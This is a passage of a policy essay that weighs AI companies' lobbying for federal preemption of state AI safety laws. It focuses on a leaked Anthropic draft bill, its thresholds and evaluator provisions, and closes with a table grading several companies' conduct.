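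As with Alcoa and Philip Morris, the test is whether the burden on rivals matches the harm they do. The laws that Anthropic has supported mostly exempt small developers, which do not train the most dangerous models, and apply equally to all large developers. Whatever Anthropic's motive, if OpenAI or Meta had to spend more than Anthropic because they had done less about the danger, they would be like the coal-powered smelter under a carbon price.

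On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026), the draft uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million. These criteria make it unlikely that the bill was meant to attack start-ups. Safety advocates made almost the opposite accusation, that the draft was too weak.

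Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the developers and could be paid by them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

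Anthropic's draft bill would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim writes that the FRONTIER Act would displace mostly the same laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in Illinois. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. The evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

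The word "imminent" could also be a problem, because a judge might well decide that a disaster with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening was not imminent, even though halving that chance was worth $100 million in the earlier example. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order would hurt the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market.

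Anthropic had a legitimate reason for some of this. Hashim says a capricious executive branch has targeted the company, and an official who can block models can use that power to punish a developer he dislikes. Requiring him to convince a judge is a sensible protection. The same fear may explain why Anthropic did not want the Commerce Department to write standards, but it does not explain the lack of any licensing for evaluators. Congress could have had an independent body license them or put basic qualifications into the law.

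Anthropic's draft is stronger than SB 53 in some respects, because SB 53 requires no outside evaluations and gives California no power to block a model. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on security and on AI systems that automate AI research. But Congress already had the FRONTIER Act before it. If Anthropic's draft had replaced that bill, the public would probably have ended up with less protection, and only Congress could have strengthened it later.

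Anthropic's explanations of its draft bill are not very consistent. In October a spokesperson defended the draft's proposals as "sensible policies" that Anthropic had been promoting since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs then admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, and that he had not read it.

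If legislators did ask for the text, Anthropic did what Néron thinks companies should do by supplying it. Amodei's ignorance may reduce his blame, but a company is responsible for the bills its lobbyists hand out. Anthropic also withdrew wording only after journalists published it. The charge of capture fails for now because no law has resulted, but the draft weakens Anthropic's claim that it puts safety ahead of its commercial interests.

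### The five questions

The external risk is the same as for SB 1047. The state laws that preemption would displace are milder than that bill and cheaper to follow, and large developers had already promised to do much of what SB 53 requires. These laws are therefore probably worth their cost, even if they reduce the risk only a little. The answers to the other three questions depend on who was lobbying and for which kind of preemption.

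| | Did it offer an equivalent? | Was it truthful? | Did it affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate supporters of the 2025 moratorium | No; the bill contained no federal safety rule | Partly; they warned of a patchwork that hardly existed for frontier models | No; the Senate removed it |
| OpenAI | No; it proposed a voluntary scheme | Its 2024 call for federal rules fits badly with its 2025 requests | Unclear |
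| Leading the Future's donors | No; they want a light national rule | Doubtful; some advertisements were about other subjects | Possibly in Bores's defeat; little in November |
| Meta | None that it has made public | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Partly; its draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act | Mostly, though it circulated the draft in private | Not so far |

The companies that lobbied for the moratorium have the weakest defence. They tried to remove every state's protection at once, for ten years, and offered nothing in exchange. They owe the public little in amends because they failed completely, but they had a real chance of success, since the House had already passed the bill.

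Leading the Future's donors gave as individuals or through an investment firm, so OpenAI can say that it did not pay for the campaign against Bores. But Brockman, one of the donors, helps run a company that imposes part of the risk, and he has a duty not to obstruct other people's protection from it, even when he uses his own money.

A company could still dispel the suspicion that it wants preemption without regulation by endorsing the FRONTIER Act, or a Senate bill of similar strength, and continuing to support it if Congress removed the preemption provision.
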